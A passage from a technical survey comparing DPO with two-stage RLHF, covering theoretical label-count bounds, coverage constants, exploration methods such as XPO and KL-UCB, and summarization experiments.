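DPO has to learn this probability even though its loss uses only the total implicit reward of each response. In the first row, the optimal policy gives "bold good" an implicit reward of 0.16 from the first token and 0.64 from the second. "Safe good" gets −0.19 from the first and nothing from the second. The totals differ by 1, as the true rewards do. If the policy left the first token at 50%, the totals would differ by only 0.64, and the predicted win rate for "bold good" would be 66% instead of 73%.

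A policy is sometimes no more complicated than its reward. If the reward is a sum of points for separate tokens, and the reference policy picks each token independently of the others, then q\* for a token is that token's points plus a constant, so learning the policy requires nothing beyond learning the reward. The extra difficulty comes from tokens whose value depends on what follows.

Swamy and colleagues make a similar point about computation. Converting between a policy and its q\* takes only logarithms and exponentials, but computing either from a reward requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem. Rewards and optimal policies can therefore correspond one-to-one without being equally simple.

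### A sparse reward whose policy is not sparse

In the task mentioned in the first section, a reward model can learn faster than DPO. Shi and colleagues prove this in Theorems 10 and 11 for two-token responses and a sparse true reward, with only k of its d weights nonzero. With n comparisons, a reward model that exploits the sparsity has an error of order (k log d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. These are the usual rates for squared errors.

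Ignoring constants, the two rates are 0.000035 and 0.001 for d = 1,000, k = 5 and a million comparisons, so they differ by a factor of about 29. The advantage disappears once k reaches about 145, because k log d is then as large as d.

DPO can't exploit the sparsity because the optimal policy's weights are not sparse. In Shi and colleagues' construction, the second token copies the first, so the first token determines how much the second adds to the reward. They choose the features so that this contribution, written as a function of the first token, depends on every feature. The policy's weights for the first token are then the sparse reward weights plus a dense vector that represents the second token's contribution.

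The construction includes the dense vector by design, so the theorems don't show that simple rewards usually lead to dense policies. It also fixes the second token's weights in advance, so someone who knew those weights and the features could compute the dense vector and subtract it. Lemma 6 in the paper gives the sparse rate for weights measured from a known offset, which suggests that a modified DPO with this offset could learn as fast as the reward model. In this example, ordinary DPO lacks the calculation of q\*, which two-stage RLHF performs in its reinforcement-learning stage.

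The result also depends on how one fits the reward. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit of all d reward weights would also have an error of order d/n. One way to get the faster rate is an ℓ0 constraint, which allows at most k nonzero weights. In general this means searching through sets of features, and there are about 8 trillion sets of 5 features out of 1,000. An ℓ1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, takes far less computation, but it generally matches that rate only if the features are not too strongly correlated. Developers don't normally use either method when they train a reward model. The theorems are informative about their models only if gradient descent on a large network favors simple rewards in a similar way.

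The separation also requires the number of comparisons to be of order d². DPO's error is then about 1/d, so both methods are fairly accurate when there are many features. Shi and colleagues do not extend the proof to responses of three or more tokens. Their experiment is small, using GPT-2 and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons.

### Why another analysis has different rates

The bounds from Nika and colleagues, covered in an earlier section, give a statistical error of order √(d_R/n) for two-stage RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where n is the sample size and d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. At a fixed β, DPO's error therefore falls faster as n grows, which looks like the opposite of Shi and colleagues' result.

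The way each bound converts error in the fitted reward into loss of value can explain the different powers of n. Suppose the squared error of the fitted reward is about d/n. The loss is at most proportional to the unsquared error, which gives a bound of order √(d/n). Close to the optimum, however, the loss in regularized value is roughly the squared error divided by β (see the section on regularization), which gives d/(βn). The RLHF bound has the first form and the DPO bound has the second. If both methods fit the same predictions, either conversion can in principle apply to either method.

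The choice of metric removes most of the apparent benefit of the faster rate. Nika and colleagues measure plain reward, so both bounds also include a KL term proportional to β, and β must shrink as the data grow for the whole bound to go to zero. They set β = √(d_P/n), which balances the two terms and gives DPO a rate of √(d_P/n), with the same power of n as RLHF. Shi and colleagues' rates are for squared errors, so the square roots of those rates also shrink as 1/√n.

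The remaining difference is how the papers count dimensions. For Nika and colleagues, RLHF has the advantage if the reward has fewer features than the policy. Shi and colleagues give both models the same d features, and RLHF has the advantage because the reward uses only a few of them. Nika and colleagues' bounds depend on the total number of features. With 1,000 features in each model, these bounds show no gap at the paper's choice of β, even if only five features affect the reward. That doesn't contradict the sparse result, because the bounds must also hold for rewards that use all 1,000.

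Nika and colleagues extend their analysis to deterministic multi-step problems, where they expect the difference between reward and policy dimensions to be larger. The recursion for q\* gives a reason to expect this, although they take the two dimensions as given in their bounds.

They also argue that DPO handles a nonlinear true reward better than RLHF does. In that case, RLHF's bound gains a constant term, while DPO's gains β times the KL divergence of the best log-linear policy from π\*. They propose to control DPO's term by lowering β, but the KL can grow almost as fast as β falls, so the term may not vanish. By the identity in the first section, it equals the regularized value that the best log-linear policy loses. In the previous section's example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, the term is 1.66 for β = 1 and 1.43 for β = 0.1, by a calculation that is not in the paper, and it stays above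 1.4 however small β becomes.

### Searching only the policies of simple rewards

Swamy and colleagues propose that real networks have an advantage much like the one in the sparse example. They call a reward function a verifier and a policy a generator. A task has a "generation-verification gap" if its reward function is simpler than the optimal policy for that reward.

On such a task, they argue, the first stage of RLHF finds a relatively simple reward, and the second stage finds the optimal policy for it. RLHF can therefore return only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. These policies are a small part of the policy class Π, so choosing among them takes fewer labels than choosing from all of Π, as DPO has to.

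Swamy and colleagues illustrate the idea with a maze. A reward model may learn what counts as success from a few routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall and are preferred to all others. Learning the policy directly requires data showing the best direction at every cell.

Their Theorem 3.1 makes part of this precise. For any set of rewards R_sim, let Π(R_sim) contain the optimal policy for each reward. If the policy class Π includes all these policies, then fitting a reward from R_sim and optimizing it gives the same result as fitting a policy from Π(R_sim) by maximum likelihood. Because R_sim can be any set, the theorem doesn't show that reward models learn simple rewards, or that human preferences are simple. An offline method could therefore have the same advantage if it searched only Π(R_sim). Swamy and colleagues see no clear way to impose that restriction except by training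 a reward model and then optimizing it.

The hypothesis seems to conflict with Swamy and colleagues' own proof that the two methods have the same optima when the reward and policy classes match. They acknowledge that matching classes contain equally many candidates, so counting candidates gives no reason for either method to need fewer labels. They answer that training is more likely to find some candidates than others. Large networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, and a simple function of the finished text can correspond to a complicated function of the partial text.

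In the earlier coin example, with seven heads in ten tosses, maximum likelihood gives a 70% chance of heads whether we fit the probability or the log-odds. If training were biased toward small numbers and halved whatever it fit, halving the probability would give 35%, while halving the log-odds of 0.85 would give 60%. Similarly, a bias toward simple rewards and a bias toward simple policies can lead to different results from the same labels. The equivalence theorems apply to exact maximum likelihood, which has no such bias.

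This explanation also depends on the data being limited. With enough comparisons, the labels would determine the policy everywhere, and even a perfect reward model would add nothing. Swamy and colleagues therefore predict that the gap between the methods vanishes as the amount of data approaches infinity.

### Tests on summarization

Swamy and colleagues tested the hypothesis with Pythia models on the TL;DR summarization task, where online DPO had beaten offline DPO even though both started from the same human comparisons. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the researchers repeated each run with three seeds.

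If the reward is simpler than the policy, a small reward model should be good enough for a large policy. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to choose the best of up to 25 samples from policies of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The size of the reward model made almost no difference, but the larger policy gave clearly better results.

The hypothesis predicts this result, but the result could have other explanations. The same noisy labels may have limited all the reward models, in which case extra capacity would not help any of them. A larger policy also writes better summaries before any preference training, so its advantage doesn't show that preferences are harder for a policy to learn.

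Shorter responses require less planning, so the optimal policy should be closer in complexity to the reward. The researchers had GPT-4o write and rank pairs of two-word summaries, then trained both an offline DPO policy and a reward model on these comparisons. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%. A further round of online DPO, starting from that policy, raised it to 23.2%, whereas the same extra round had added almost 10 points on full-length summaries.

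A ceiling does not explain the small gain, because GPT-4o's own summaries still won more than three quarters of the comparisons. But shortening the response changes both the relative complexity of reward and policy and how much per-token changes compound. In the earlier example, making every token 1.2 times as likely made a 50-token response about 9,100 times as likely, but it would make a two-token response only 1.44 times as likely. An explanation based on coverage or weak regularization therefore also predicts a smaller gap for shorter responses. For the same reason, finding a larger gap on long agentic tasks, as Swamy and colleagues predict, would not by itself distinguish the two explanations.

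The other way to remove the gap is to make the reward harder to learn. ROUGE-L measures roughly how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference summary. The models are not given that reference. To compute the score exactly, a reward model would have to store the reference summary for every prompt, and a policy with the same information could copy it out. Swamy and colleagues ranked samples from the policy by ROUGE-L and trained on the rankings. Offline DPO scored 0.354 on validation prompts, and the score was 0.352 after a round of online DPO.

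A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve. This test keeps the responses at full length, which makes the result harder to explain by coverage alone. However, the same result could occur if the reward model learned the score badly. The prompt doesn't contain the exact wording of the hidden summary, so on a new prompt a reward model can at best predict the expected overlap. That prediction might be fairly simple, such as a preference for words that stand out in the post. Reporting how accurately the reward model ranked new summaries by ROUGE-L would help separate these possibilities.

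Swamy and colleagues also trained both methods on smaller and smaller fractions of the human comparisons. Online DPO, starting from the supervised fine-tuned policy, kept a lead of about 10 to 12 points at every fraction. In a later version of the paper, the lead in the main comparison was about 6 points, so its size seems to depend on details of the set-up.

Swamy and colleagues consider the constant gap compatible with their hypothesis because more data may let the reward model learn a more complicated reward that is still simpler than its optimal policy, and the dataset may be far too small for the gap to close. That is possible, but a shrinking gap would have been equally compatible with the hypothesis. We would also expect a constant gap from a cause that extra labels don't remove, such as a restricted policy class or training responses from the wrong distribution.

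### How much depends on who wrote the responses?

One of Swamy and colleagues' own experiments gives some support to the explanation based on the wrong distribution. They designed it to test whether reward models do better because they can learn from more varied data than policies can. They replaced the human comparisons, whose responses came from many different policies, with a narrower dataset in which the supervised fine-tuned model wrote all the responses and GPT-4o picked the winners.

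Swamy and colleagues report that offline DPO won 56.8% of comparisons on this dataset and that online DPO, starting from the same supervised model, won 58.8%. Online DPO's lead had shrunk from about 6 points to 2. They find this unsurprising, because the online run in effect only replaces GPT-4o's labels on the supervised model's samples with the reward model's. But their hypothesis predicts an advantage here too, because the online run still learned from a reward model and full-length summaries were no easier to write than before.

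The narrower data gave offline DPO training pairs from its own reference policy, which it lacked in the main experiment, so much of the original lead may have come from the source of the responses. But the labeller also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that source. GPT-4o was also the judge, which may have favored the run that used its labels directly.

Swamy and colleagues give more weight to another run, in which online DPO started from the offline DPO policy and reached 65.2%, a gain of 8.4 points with no new labels from GPT-4o. A difference in the original data can't explain the gain, since all of that data came from the supervised model. Longer training may explain part of it, but in the main experiment a second pass of offline DPO added only 2.5 points. The run also drew its new samples from an improved policy, so the gain could come from a reward that is easier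 to learn, from better responses to compare, or from both.

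## Collecting new labels during training: how many are needed

Once raters label the policy's new responses, training gains information about what people prefer, so the data-processing argument no longer applies. Theorists' estimates of how many labels a learner needs differ greatly. Some grow only logarithmically in 1/error, while others grow exponentially in 1/β. Theorists also disagree on whether the learner has to seek out unfamiliar responses.

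### A limit on labels for the reference's responses

Kim and colleagues study log-linear policies whose parameter vector θ has norm at most B. The learner has to recover the optimal policy's parameters, θ\*. An error of ε in θ corresponds to a reward error of about βε and a KL divergence of order ε² from the optimal policy. Let C be the worst feature-based coverage constant for the optimal policy among all policies whose parameters are within distance B of θ\*.

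Their Theorem 2.2 concerns a learner who has labels only for pairs of responses generated by the reference policy. In some cases, no method can use n such pairs to bring the error below order √(C/n), ignoring the number of features. Reaching an error of ε in those cases therefore takes at least order C/ε² labels. This limit applies to two-stage RLHF as well as DPO, because fitting a reward model adds no labels. In a typical hard case, the reference policy puts nearly all its probability on one response, while the optimal policy spreads its probability almost evenly over many. Few pairs then contain the responses the learner needs to compare.

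The limit depends on which model wrote the responses, not on when raters labelled them. If a model other than the reference model wrote the pairs, the limit depends on that model's coverage instead of the reference model's.

### Why a second round helps

This calculation, which is not from any paper, shows what new labels can change. The reference policy generates y₁ 99.9% of the time and y₂ 0.1% of the time. The true reward of y₂ is 0.69 higher, so y₂ wins 67% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy generates each response half the time.

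Only 0.2% of pairs sampled from the reference policy contain both responses. The rest compare a response with itself, so they provide no information. Half of the pairs sampled from the optimal policy are informative, 250 times the share under the reference policy. This ratio equals the reference policy's coverage constant for the optimal policy.

Suppose the log-odds of y₂ against y₁ must be accurate to within 0.1, so that the policy writes y₂ between about 47.5% and 52.5% of the time. Because the labels are noisy, this takes about 45,000 informative comparisons, which means drawing about 22.5 million pairs from the reference.

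An online learner can begin with 500,000 pairs from the reference, of which about 1,000 are informative. It can use those 1,000 to estimate the log-odds to within about 0.67, so the updated policy typically writes y₂ between 34% and 66% of the time. At either end of that range, 45% of the updated policy's pairs are informative, and another 100,000 pairs are enough.

| Target error in the log-odds | Pairs, all from the reference | Pairs, with a second round from the updated policy |
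|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225,000 | 225,000 (no second round needed) |
| 0.1 | 22.5 million | 0.6 million |
| 0.01 | 2.25 billion | 10.5 million |

Both learners initially need the same number of labels, because neither can estimate the reward of y₂ until the reference policy has produced it a few hundred times. After that, the online learner needs fewer labels, but its advantage levels off near a factor of 250, the coverage constant. In both columns, each extra digit of accuracy eventually multiplies the number of labels by 100.

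Kim and colleagues call this mechanism the coverage improvement principle. A better policy covers the optimal policy better, so its responses make more informative pairs, and training on those pairs improves the policy further.

### Fast convergence and its error floor

Their online DPO algorithm runs for K rounds. In each round, the current policy writes n new pairs, an oracle labels them, and the learner minimizes the DPO loss on this newest batch alone. The reference policy in the loss stays fixed. Theorem 3.2 gives, with high probability and leaving out logarithms and factors for the features,

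$$\|\hat\theta_K-\theta^*\|^2\ \lesssim\ \max\Big(\frac{B^2}{n},\ B^2\eta^{2K}\Big).$$

Each round shrinks the error by a factor of η, a number below 1 that one can choose. The batch size n must be at least of order C/η².

The proof tracks the distance r between the current parameters and θ\*. After one more round, the squared distance is proportional to C(r)/n, where C(r) is the worst coverage constant within distance r of θ\*. C(r) falls to 1 as r goes to zero, so each round of fitting is more accurate than the last. If n is much smaller than C, the distance may not shrink in the first round, and the proof doesn't apply.

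The exponential term falls with the number of rounds and not with the number of labels in a round. The other term, B²/n, is an error floor. Extra rounds do not lower it, since the algorithm fits only the newest batch, so an error of ε still requires a batch of order B²/ε². This is the usual 1/√n limit for noisy labels. In the total number of labels, Corollary 3.3 therefore has two parts:

$$n_{\text{offline}}\ \gtrsim\ \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{online}}\ \approx\ \max\Big(\frac{B^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C\log\frac{B}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

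The paper's introduction gives the online total as C log(1/ε) and omits the B²/ε² term. If C is a million and B is 14, and we ignore constants, the logarithmic term is larger until the error falls to about 0.005. At an error of 0.1, the online method needs about 5 million labels and the offline method 100 million. At 0.001, they need about 200 million and one trillion, and below that error both totals grow as 1/ε². Collecting new labels therefore removes the factor C from the 1/ε² term, but precise estimates still require many labels.

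If coverage gets worse fast enough with distance, a better schedule also removes the logarithm. Under this schedule, the learner starts with a batch of order C, then uses smaller and smaller batches, and finishes with one large batch for precision. Kim and colleagues take this as a hint that labels are most useful early and late in training.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

The oracle has to label each pair with the true Bradley–Terry probabilities. The policy class has to contain the optimal policy, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and a known bound B. The learner also has to minimize the loss exactly, which is easy here because the loss is convex for log-linear policies.

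The optimal policy's responses also have to vary in every feature direction, with variance at least λ. The squared error grows with 1/λ, and λ can be at most of order 1/d for d features. The function √C(r) has to be convex in r, but this is a mild condition because one can always replace C(r) with an upper bound that satisfies it, such as e^(2r).

The simplified rates above also take β to be of order 1/B, which amounts to assuming that true rewards are bounded. Without this assumption, the floor is multiplied by e^(4βB), because it is hard to infer the size of a reward difference from a win rate near 0% or 100%.

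DPO and reward-model fitting have the same loss for log-linear policies, so a two-stage method that refits its reward model to the same new labels would have the same guarantee. The theorem compares two sources of labelled responses, and online DPO is only one way to use the better one.

### Adding new labels to a designed dataset

The learner can avoid the initial label requirement C if the responses do not have to come from the reference. Kim and colleagues describe a hybrid method that draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses. They choose this distribution, called an optimal design, so that comparisons are informative about every direction in feature space. A developer can write this half of the data before training starts.

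Theorem 4.4 shows that two rounds with on the order of dB²/ε² labels are enough, and this number doesn't depend on C or λ. The theorem measures error only in directions where the optimal policy's responses vary. In the first round, the labels from the design produce a policy that covers the optimal policy well. That policy's own responses then reduce the remaining error in the second round. The earlier method of Xiong and colleagues needs about d rounds and must recompute its "enhancer" policy after each one.

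In the two-response example, the design would give y₁ and y₂ equal probability, so about 90,000 pairs would give an error of 0.1. The design is simple to compute with two responses, but for a language model it requires solving a problem over all possible responses to every prompt. Kim and colleagues leave open whether this must be done for every prompt.

The label count for a hybrid method can also include coverage as an added term. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists such a result by an earlier group, with a label count of order C²/β² + 1/(βε), where ε is now the loss in regularized value and C is a different coverage constant. As in Corollary 3.3, the coverage term is separate from the precision term and does not grow as ε shrinks. However, this C can be arbitrarily large.

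### When online DPO never finds the good response

Ordinary online DPO is weakest in its first round, and Xie and colleagues built their Proposition 2.1 around this weakness. Their example has two responses, a good one with reward 1 and an ordinary one with reward ½. The reference policy produces the good response with probability e^(−1/(8β)). The policy class contains only the reference policy and the optimal policy.

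Online DPO starts at the reference policy and almost always draws the ordinary response twice. Such a pair has the same DPO loss under every policy, and the proof assumes that the learner breaks this tie by staying at the reference policy. With probability at least 1/e, the good response does not appear in the first ½·e^(1/(8β)) pairs, and until it does, the policy's regularized value is at least ⅛ below the optimum.

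This number is about 6 pairs at β = 0.05, 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. The rewards in the example differ by only ½. If they differed by more, the same counts would occur at larger values of β.

Xie and colleagues show that iterative and offline DPO fail in the same way. Their proposition covers only methods that sample passively, and the same paper presents an algorithm to which it does not apply. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a limit on any learner that starts from the reference, and use it to explain why their own batches must be at least of order C.

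### How optimism helps

That algorithm, XPO (exploratory preference optimization), pairs each response from the current policy with one from the reference, ỹ. The term it adds to the DPO loss is α times the sum of log π(ỹ), which pushes probability away from the reference's responses. To see why this is a form of optimism, recall that for the policy π that is optimal for a reward r,

$$\beta\log Z = r(\tilde y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tilde y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y)}.$$

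The left side is the highest regularized value achievable under r. A policy that gives the reference's usual responses little probability therefore corresponds to a reward under which other responses are much better. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO selects one of this kind.

In the two-response example, the added term immediately breaks the tie in favor of the optimal policy. The learner then draws the good response and gets labels that compare it with the ordinary one. If the response had been bad, the learner would have discovered the mistake from those labels.

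Theorem 3.1 of Xie and colleagues bounds XPO's shortfall in regularized value after T labels by order √(C_cov/T), times factors that depend on the range of rewards and the size of the policy class. C_cov, the "coverability" of the class, is the smallest coverage constant that a single data distribution can achieve for all its policies. It does not depend on how good the reference policy is, and in the example it is at most 2. The theorem assumes that the class contains the optimal policy, that |log π/π_ref| is bounded, and that the learner exactly minimizes its training loss.

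Optimism is useful when there are few plausible alternatives, each rare. Suppose the reference produces each of 100 unusual responses once in a million draws, and one of them is clearly the best. Trying each in 50 comparisons takes 5,000 labels. Passive sampling would need about 500,000 pairs to produce the best one even once on average. But if every possible text were a separate candidate, and labels on one text gave no information about the others, C_cov would be as large as the number of texts and optimism would not help.

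The added term also makes the loss non-convex, even for log-linear policies, so training is not guaranteed to find the minimum. In a small experiment, Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with an AI preference model as labeller. XPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 27.3% for iterative DPO with the same set-up, and 27.2 against 24.9 on Arena-Hard. These results are weak evidence for optimism. Xie and colleagues caution that different random seeds can change such scores by 3 to 4 points. The run also departed from the theorem, since both responses in each pair came from the current policy and the added term was zero in the last round.

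### Labels and samples are separate costs

In the two-response example, a developer could discard every pair that contains the same response twice and send the rest to raters. The 22.5 million pairs from the reference would then need only 45,000 labels. Poor coverage increases the amount of text the model has to generate, but it increases the number of labels only if raters judge every pair.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, make this distinction precise. They count calls to the model that generate a response separately from queries for its reward. Their setting has log-linear policies again, and one hidden good response that the reference rarely writes. Let C\* be the largest probability ratio between the optimal policy and the reference. Theorem 2.1 shows that any algorithm, however it explores, needs at least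 order

$$\min\big(C_*,\ e^{1/(2\beta)},\ e^{\beta^2 d/2}\big)$$

generated responses, unless it labels at least an eighth of all possible responses. The learner can either draw from the reference until the hidden response appears, or search through parameter vectors until one of them makes it likely.

This lower bound applies to the number of responses generated, so it does not contradict XPO's guarantee, which is about the number of labels. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that limits both. It draws many unlabelled pairs from the reference and requests labels only when the responses in a pair differ in a feature direction that earlier pairs have not covered. It then draws further responses from a policy that does not use the reward estimates in directions that remain uncertain. For rewards between 0 and 1, the number of labels is of order d²/(β·min(ε, β)),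 leaving out logarithms, and does not depend on C\*. The algorithm uses numerical rewards, but Foster and colleagues say that it extends readily to comparisons.

The algorithm needs far more generated responses than labels. With 10 features, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give about 100,000 labels and 10¹² times C\* generated responses, again ignoring constants. The finished policy also needs about C\* draws from the reference for each response it returns. The algorithm mainly shows that the number of labels can be separated from the number of generated responses, and a developer could not run it on a task with poor coverage.

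Foster and colleagues also prove that algorithms that explore only with log-linear policies, as XPO does in this setting, cannot in general both use few labels and run fast. But if the optimal policy has a suitable token-by-token form, the amount of generation needed depends on coverage of single tokens. In the earlier example of 50 tokens, each 1.2 times as likely under the target, the relevant ratio would be 1.2 instead of 9,100.

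### Greedy sampling and the size of β

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion from XPO. Like XPO, its algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, but adds nothing to encourage exploration. It fits the preference model by maximum likelihood, then switches to the policy that is optimal under the fitted model.

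Regret is the sum over T rounds of each policy's loss in regularized value. With a KL penalty of strength β, regret has been proved to grow only as log T, compared with the usual √T without the penalty. The penalty helps because, as with fixed data, the loss after t labels is about 1/(βt), and these losses add up to about (log T)/β.

Exploration is unnecessary in this theorem because bounded rewards limit probability ratios, as in the section on coverage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability, so samples from the reference policy cover all these policies. The reference policy produces every response at least about 37% as often as any of these policies does when β = 1, but this lower bound falls to about 0.005% when β = 0.1.

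The constant in the guarantee for greedy sampling grows accordingly. For a setting with preference labels, Ji and colleagues list it as e^(2/β)/β, multiplied by measures of the size of the model class. Their own algorithm, KL-UCB, has a constant of only 1/β. It is optimistic, meaning that it adds a bonus to each response's average score and samples from the policy that is optimal for these inflated scores. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries that response more often.

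| β | Greedy sampling, e^(2/β)/β | KL-UCB, 1/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 109 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 110,000 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 billion | 10 |

At β = 0.1, the greedy guarantee becomes meaningful only after billions of labels. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) similarly criticizes an earlier bound for giving no meaningful guarantee as β goes to zero, where the ordinary √T rate should reappear.

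Ji and colleagues prove that the √T rate reappears for KL-UCB when β is small. With m possible responses and T rounds, its regret is of order (m/β)·log²T when β is above √(m/T), and about √(mT) when β is below it. For 10 responses and a million rounds, that threshold is about 0.003. They also prove nearly matching lower bounds, so no algorithm can do much better. Their learner observes a noisy numerical reward for a single response rather than a comparison, so the constants may not carry over exactly to preference labels.

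Greedy sampling cannot avoid some exponential growth in the number of labels needed. In the example of Xie and colleagues, a greedy learner also starts at the reference and learns nothing until the good response appears. That example requires only about e^(1/(8β)) pairs, far fewer than the greedy upper bound allows, and it is unclear where between these two figures the number actually needed lies. The two conclusions are still compatible, because greedy sampling suffices when β is large relative to the rewards, and deliberate exploration can save an enormous number of labels when β is small.

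Huang and colleagues prove that covering a single policy is not enough when preferences are general, yet Wu and colleagues report an offline guarantee for general preferences under that kind of coverage. The same ratio bound may resolve this apparent conflict. At a fixed β, data that cover the optimal policy also cover every other candidate, up to a factor of e^(2/β). Wu and colleagues' guarantee can therefore hold at each β, but its constant becomes useless as β goes to zero.

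### Finding only the best response

All these results require the learner to estimate rewards or policies precisely. Kang asks only that the fitted reward rank the best response first, and proves in Theorem 5 that the expected loss then falls exponentially with the number of offline comparisons n:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{temperature-zero regret}]\ \le\ 2\,\Delta_{\max}\,N\,e^{-cn}.$$

Here Δ_max is the largest possible loss and N measures the size of the reward class. Reaching an expected loss of ε therefore takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons, with no labels collected during training.

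The theorem requires that, for every reward function in the class, the best response to each prompt beats all others by at least a fixed margin. It also requires that the class be compact and contain the true reward, and that the learner find the exact best fit. Under these conditions, a reward function either picks the right responses and loses nothing, or loses at least a fixed amount. Any function that loses something also predicts the labels worse than the true reward does, by a fixed gap γ. The chance that randomness in the labels obscures a gap of that size falls exponentially with n, at a rate c proportional to γ².

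To see how ranking and estimation differ, suppose one response has a reward 1 higher than another's, so it wins 73% of comparisons, and the learner picks whichever response wins more often.

| Direct comparisons | Chance of picking the worse response | Standard error of the reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4.8% | 0.68 |
| 51 | 0.02% | 0.32 |
| 101 | Less than 0.0001% | 0.22 |

After 101 comparisons, the learner can almost certainly identify the better response, but its estimate of the difference in reward is still rough. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.22 in that estimate changes the policy's log-odds by 2.2, enough to move the probability of a response from 50% to 90%. The logarithmic growth in Kang's theorem is therefore compatible with the offline lower bound of Kim and colleagues, which applies to a learner that has to recover those probabilities.

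The theorems also differ in whether they allow near-ties. In the lower bound, several rare responses are almost equally good, and the differences between them can shrink as the number of labels grows. The margin condition excludes such cases. Real responses often have near-duplicates with almost the same reward, so the condition is unlikely to hold exactly for text. Kang defends the condition by arguing that raters cannot reliably distinguish very small differences anyway.

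Poor coverage also affects Kang's result, although the rate does not appear to depend on it. The gap γ is an average over pairs from the reference, so an error about a rare response barely changes it. Suppose the reference writes one of two responses once in a thousand draws, and the learner has to decide whether its reward is 1 higher or 1 lower than the other's. By a calculation that is not in the paper, the theorem's constant then requires about a billion comparisons for each factor of e in accuracy. This is very pessimistic, because about 25,500 pairs from the reference would contain 51 direct comparisons of the two responses on average, enough for a failure rate of roughly 0.02%. That is still 500 times as many pairs as the learner would need if every pair compared the two responses directly.

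For greedy online training, the total loss stays bounded no matter how long training lasts (Theorem 4). The constant in this bound is worse than the offline one because the proof allows for the largest possible difference between the current policy and the reference, which is again exponential in 1/β. The two theorems therefore give no reason to think that collecting labels online finds the best response faster.

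In Kang's simulation, which had six possible responses, exponential decay fit the offline loss better than 1/n decay. It explained 88% of the variation in the loss's logarithm, compared with 66% for 1/n decay. The reference policy produced all six responses equally often, so the simulation did not test the effect of poor coverage.

### The guarantees compared

In the table, C is each paper's own coverage constant, ε is the target error, and T is the number of rounds. The rates omit constant factors and most logarithms.

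| Result | Which responses get labels | Target | Main assumptions | Labels or rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, offline limit | Pairs from the reference | Optimal policy's parameters | Log-linear policies, worst case | At least C/ε² |
| Kim and colleagues, online DPO | New pairs from the current policy | Same | Exact Bradley–Terry labels, bounded rewards, varied features, batches of at least C | B²/ε² + C log(B/ε) |
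| Kim and colleagues, hybrid | Half from the current policy, half from a design | Same, in directions the optimal policy uses | Log-linear policies, bounded rewards, a computable design | dB²/ε² |
| Xie and colleagues, limit on DPO | Pairs from the reference or current policy | Regularized value within ⅛ | Two responses, unfavorable tie-breaking | More than ½·e^(1/(8β)) |
| Xie and colleagues, XPO | One response from the current policy, one from the reference | Regularized value | Realizability, bounded ratios, exact minimum | C_cov/ε² |
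| Foster and colleagues, SpannerSampling | Responses that are informative about new features | Regularized value | Log-linear policies, bounded rewards | d²/(β·min(ε, β)), with generation growing with C\* |
| Wu and colleagues, greedy sampling | One response from the current policy, one from the reference | Total loss in regularized value | Realizability, rewards between 0 and 1 | e^(2/β)/β · log T |
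| Ji and colleagues, KL-UCB | Single responses, with numerical rewards | Total loss in regularized value | m separate responses | (m/β)·log²T, or √(mT) for tiny β |
| Kang, offline | Pairs from the reference | Best response only | Margin for every reward in a compact, realizable class | log(1/ε), with coverage in the constant |
| Kang, greedy online | New responses from the current policy | Total loss from the top-ranked response | Same | Bounded for all T |

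## Experiments that change only the training samples

The guarantees for online training depend heavily on which policy generates the responses. An experiment can test this by keeping the loss fixed and changing only the source of the responses. The test is cleanest when a model fitted to the original comparisons evaluates the new responses, so that the online learner gets no extra labels. By the data-processing argument, any advantage of online training must then come from better use of the same information.

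Tang and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues studied when fresh samples matter most. Swamy and colleagues made similar comparisons with DPO in 2025, as did Lanchantin and colleagues. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and Cai tried to separate the effect of new responses from the effect of the model that labels them.

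| Study | Loss or algorithm | Source of the original labels | Source of labels on new responses | New preference information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | IPO | Large "golden" preference model | Smaller model fitted to the golden labels | No |
| Tajwar and colleagues | PPO and others | Hand-written reward or "gold" reward model | Reward model fitted to those labels | No, except in a toy task with a known reward |
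| Swamy and colleagues | DPO | Human raters | Reward model fitted to the human labels | No |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | DPO | Program that checks answers | The same program | Yes |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, instructions | DPO | Public reward model, Athene-RM-8B | The same reward model | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | DPO | "Golden" reward model | Smaller model fitted to the golden labels | No |

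### The same responses in a different order

Tang and colleagues used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena. They trained an 11-billion-parameter golden preference model on the original labels, used it to relabel every pair, and treated its judgements as the true preferences.

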